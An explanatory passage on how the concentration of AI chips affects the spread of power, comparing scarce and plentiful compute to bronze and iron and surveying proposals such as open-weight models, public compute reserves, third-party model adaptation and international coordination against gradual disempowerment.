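Drago and Laine compare the effects of bronze and iron on ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people, and power became less concentrated. Scarce chips resemble bronze in this comparison, but plentiful chips won't spread power as iron did if they all sit in a few companies' data centres.

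Open-weight models help only people with enough hardware to run them. If the world's 8 billion people shared the chips in Li and Bye's estimate equally, each could use one frontier agent for about 5 to 30 minutes a day. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, each could use an agent for almost six hours a day. Open models will therefore spread power much more effectively if computing becomes plentiful or if small models become good enough. Drago and Laine want developers to make models that run on local machines, and they hope every home will eventually have a suitable chip.

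While computing is scarce, a public supply of it could matter more than open models. Forethought warns that even if everyone can use the same model, a few people could have exclusive access to the best abilities if only they have enough computing to get them. A government could reserve chips for courts, legislators and independent auditors. In Li and Bye's estimate, 1% of the chips could run 300,000 to 1.7 million frontier agents. The government would have to share control of the reserved chips with other institutions, or the reserve would give the government's own leaders more power.

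Laws can also spread control without giving everyone a copy of the model. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms adapt their models to different users' interests. Users would have more choice over how their AI behaves, but they would still depend on whoever owns the chips.

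Forethought proposes sharing AI for general work and strategy with the public wherever possible, but restricting AI that can design weapons and having several government bodies oversee it. Wider access makes it harder for one person to seize power, but easier for criminals or hostile states to misuse AI. Scarce computing limits that misuse somewhat, so the case for restricting the most dangerous models becomes stronger as chips become plentiful.

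Kulveit and colleagues doubt that restrictions on AI's influence can last. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind those that don't. They recommend international coordination but say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing a gradual loss of human influence.
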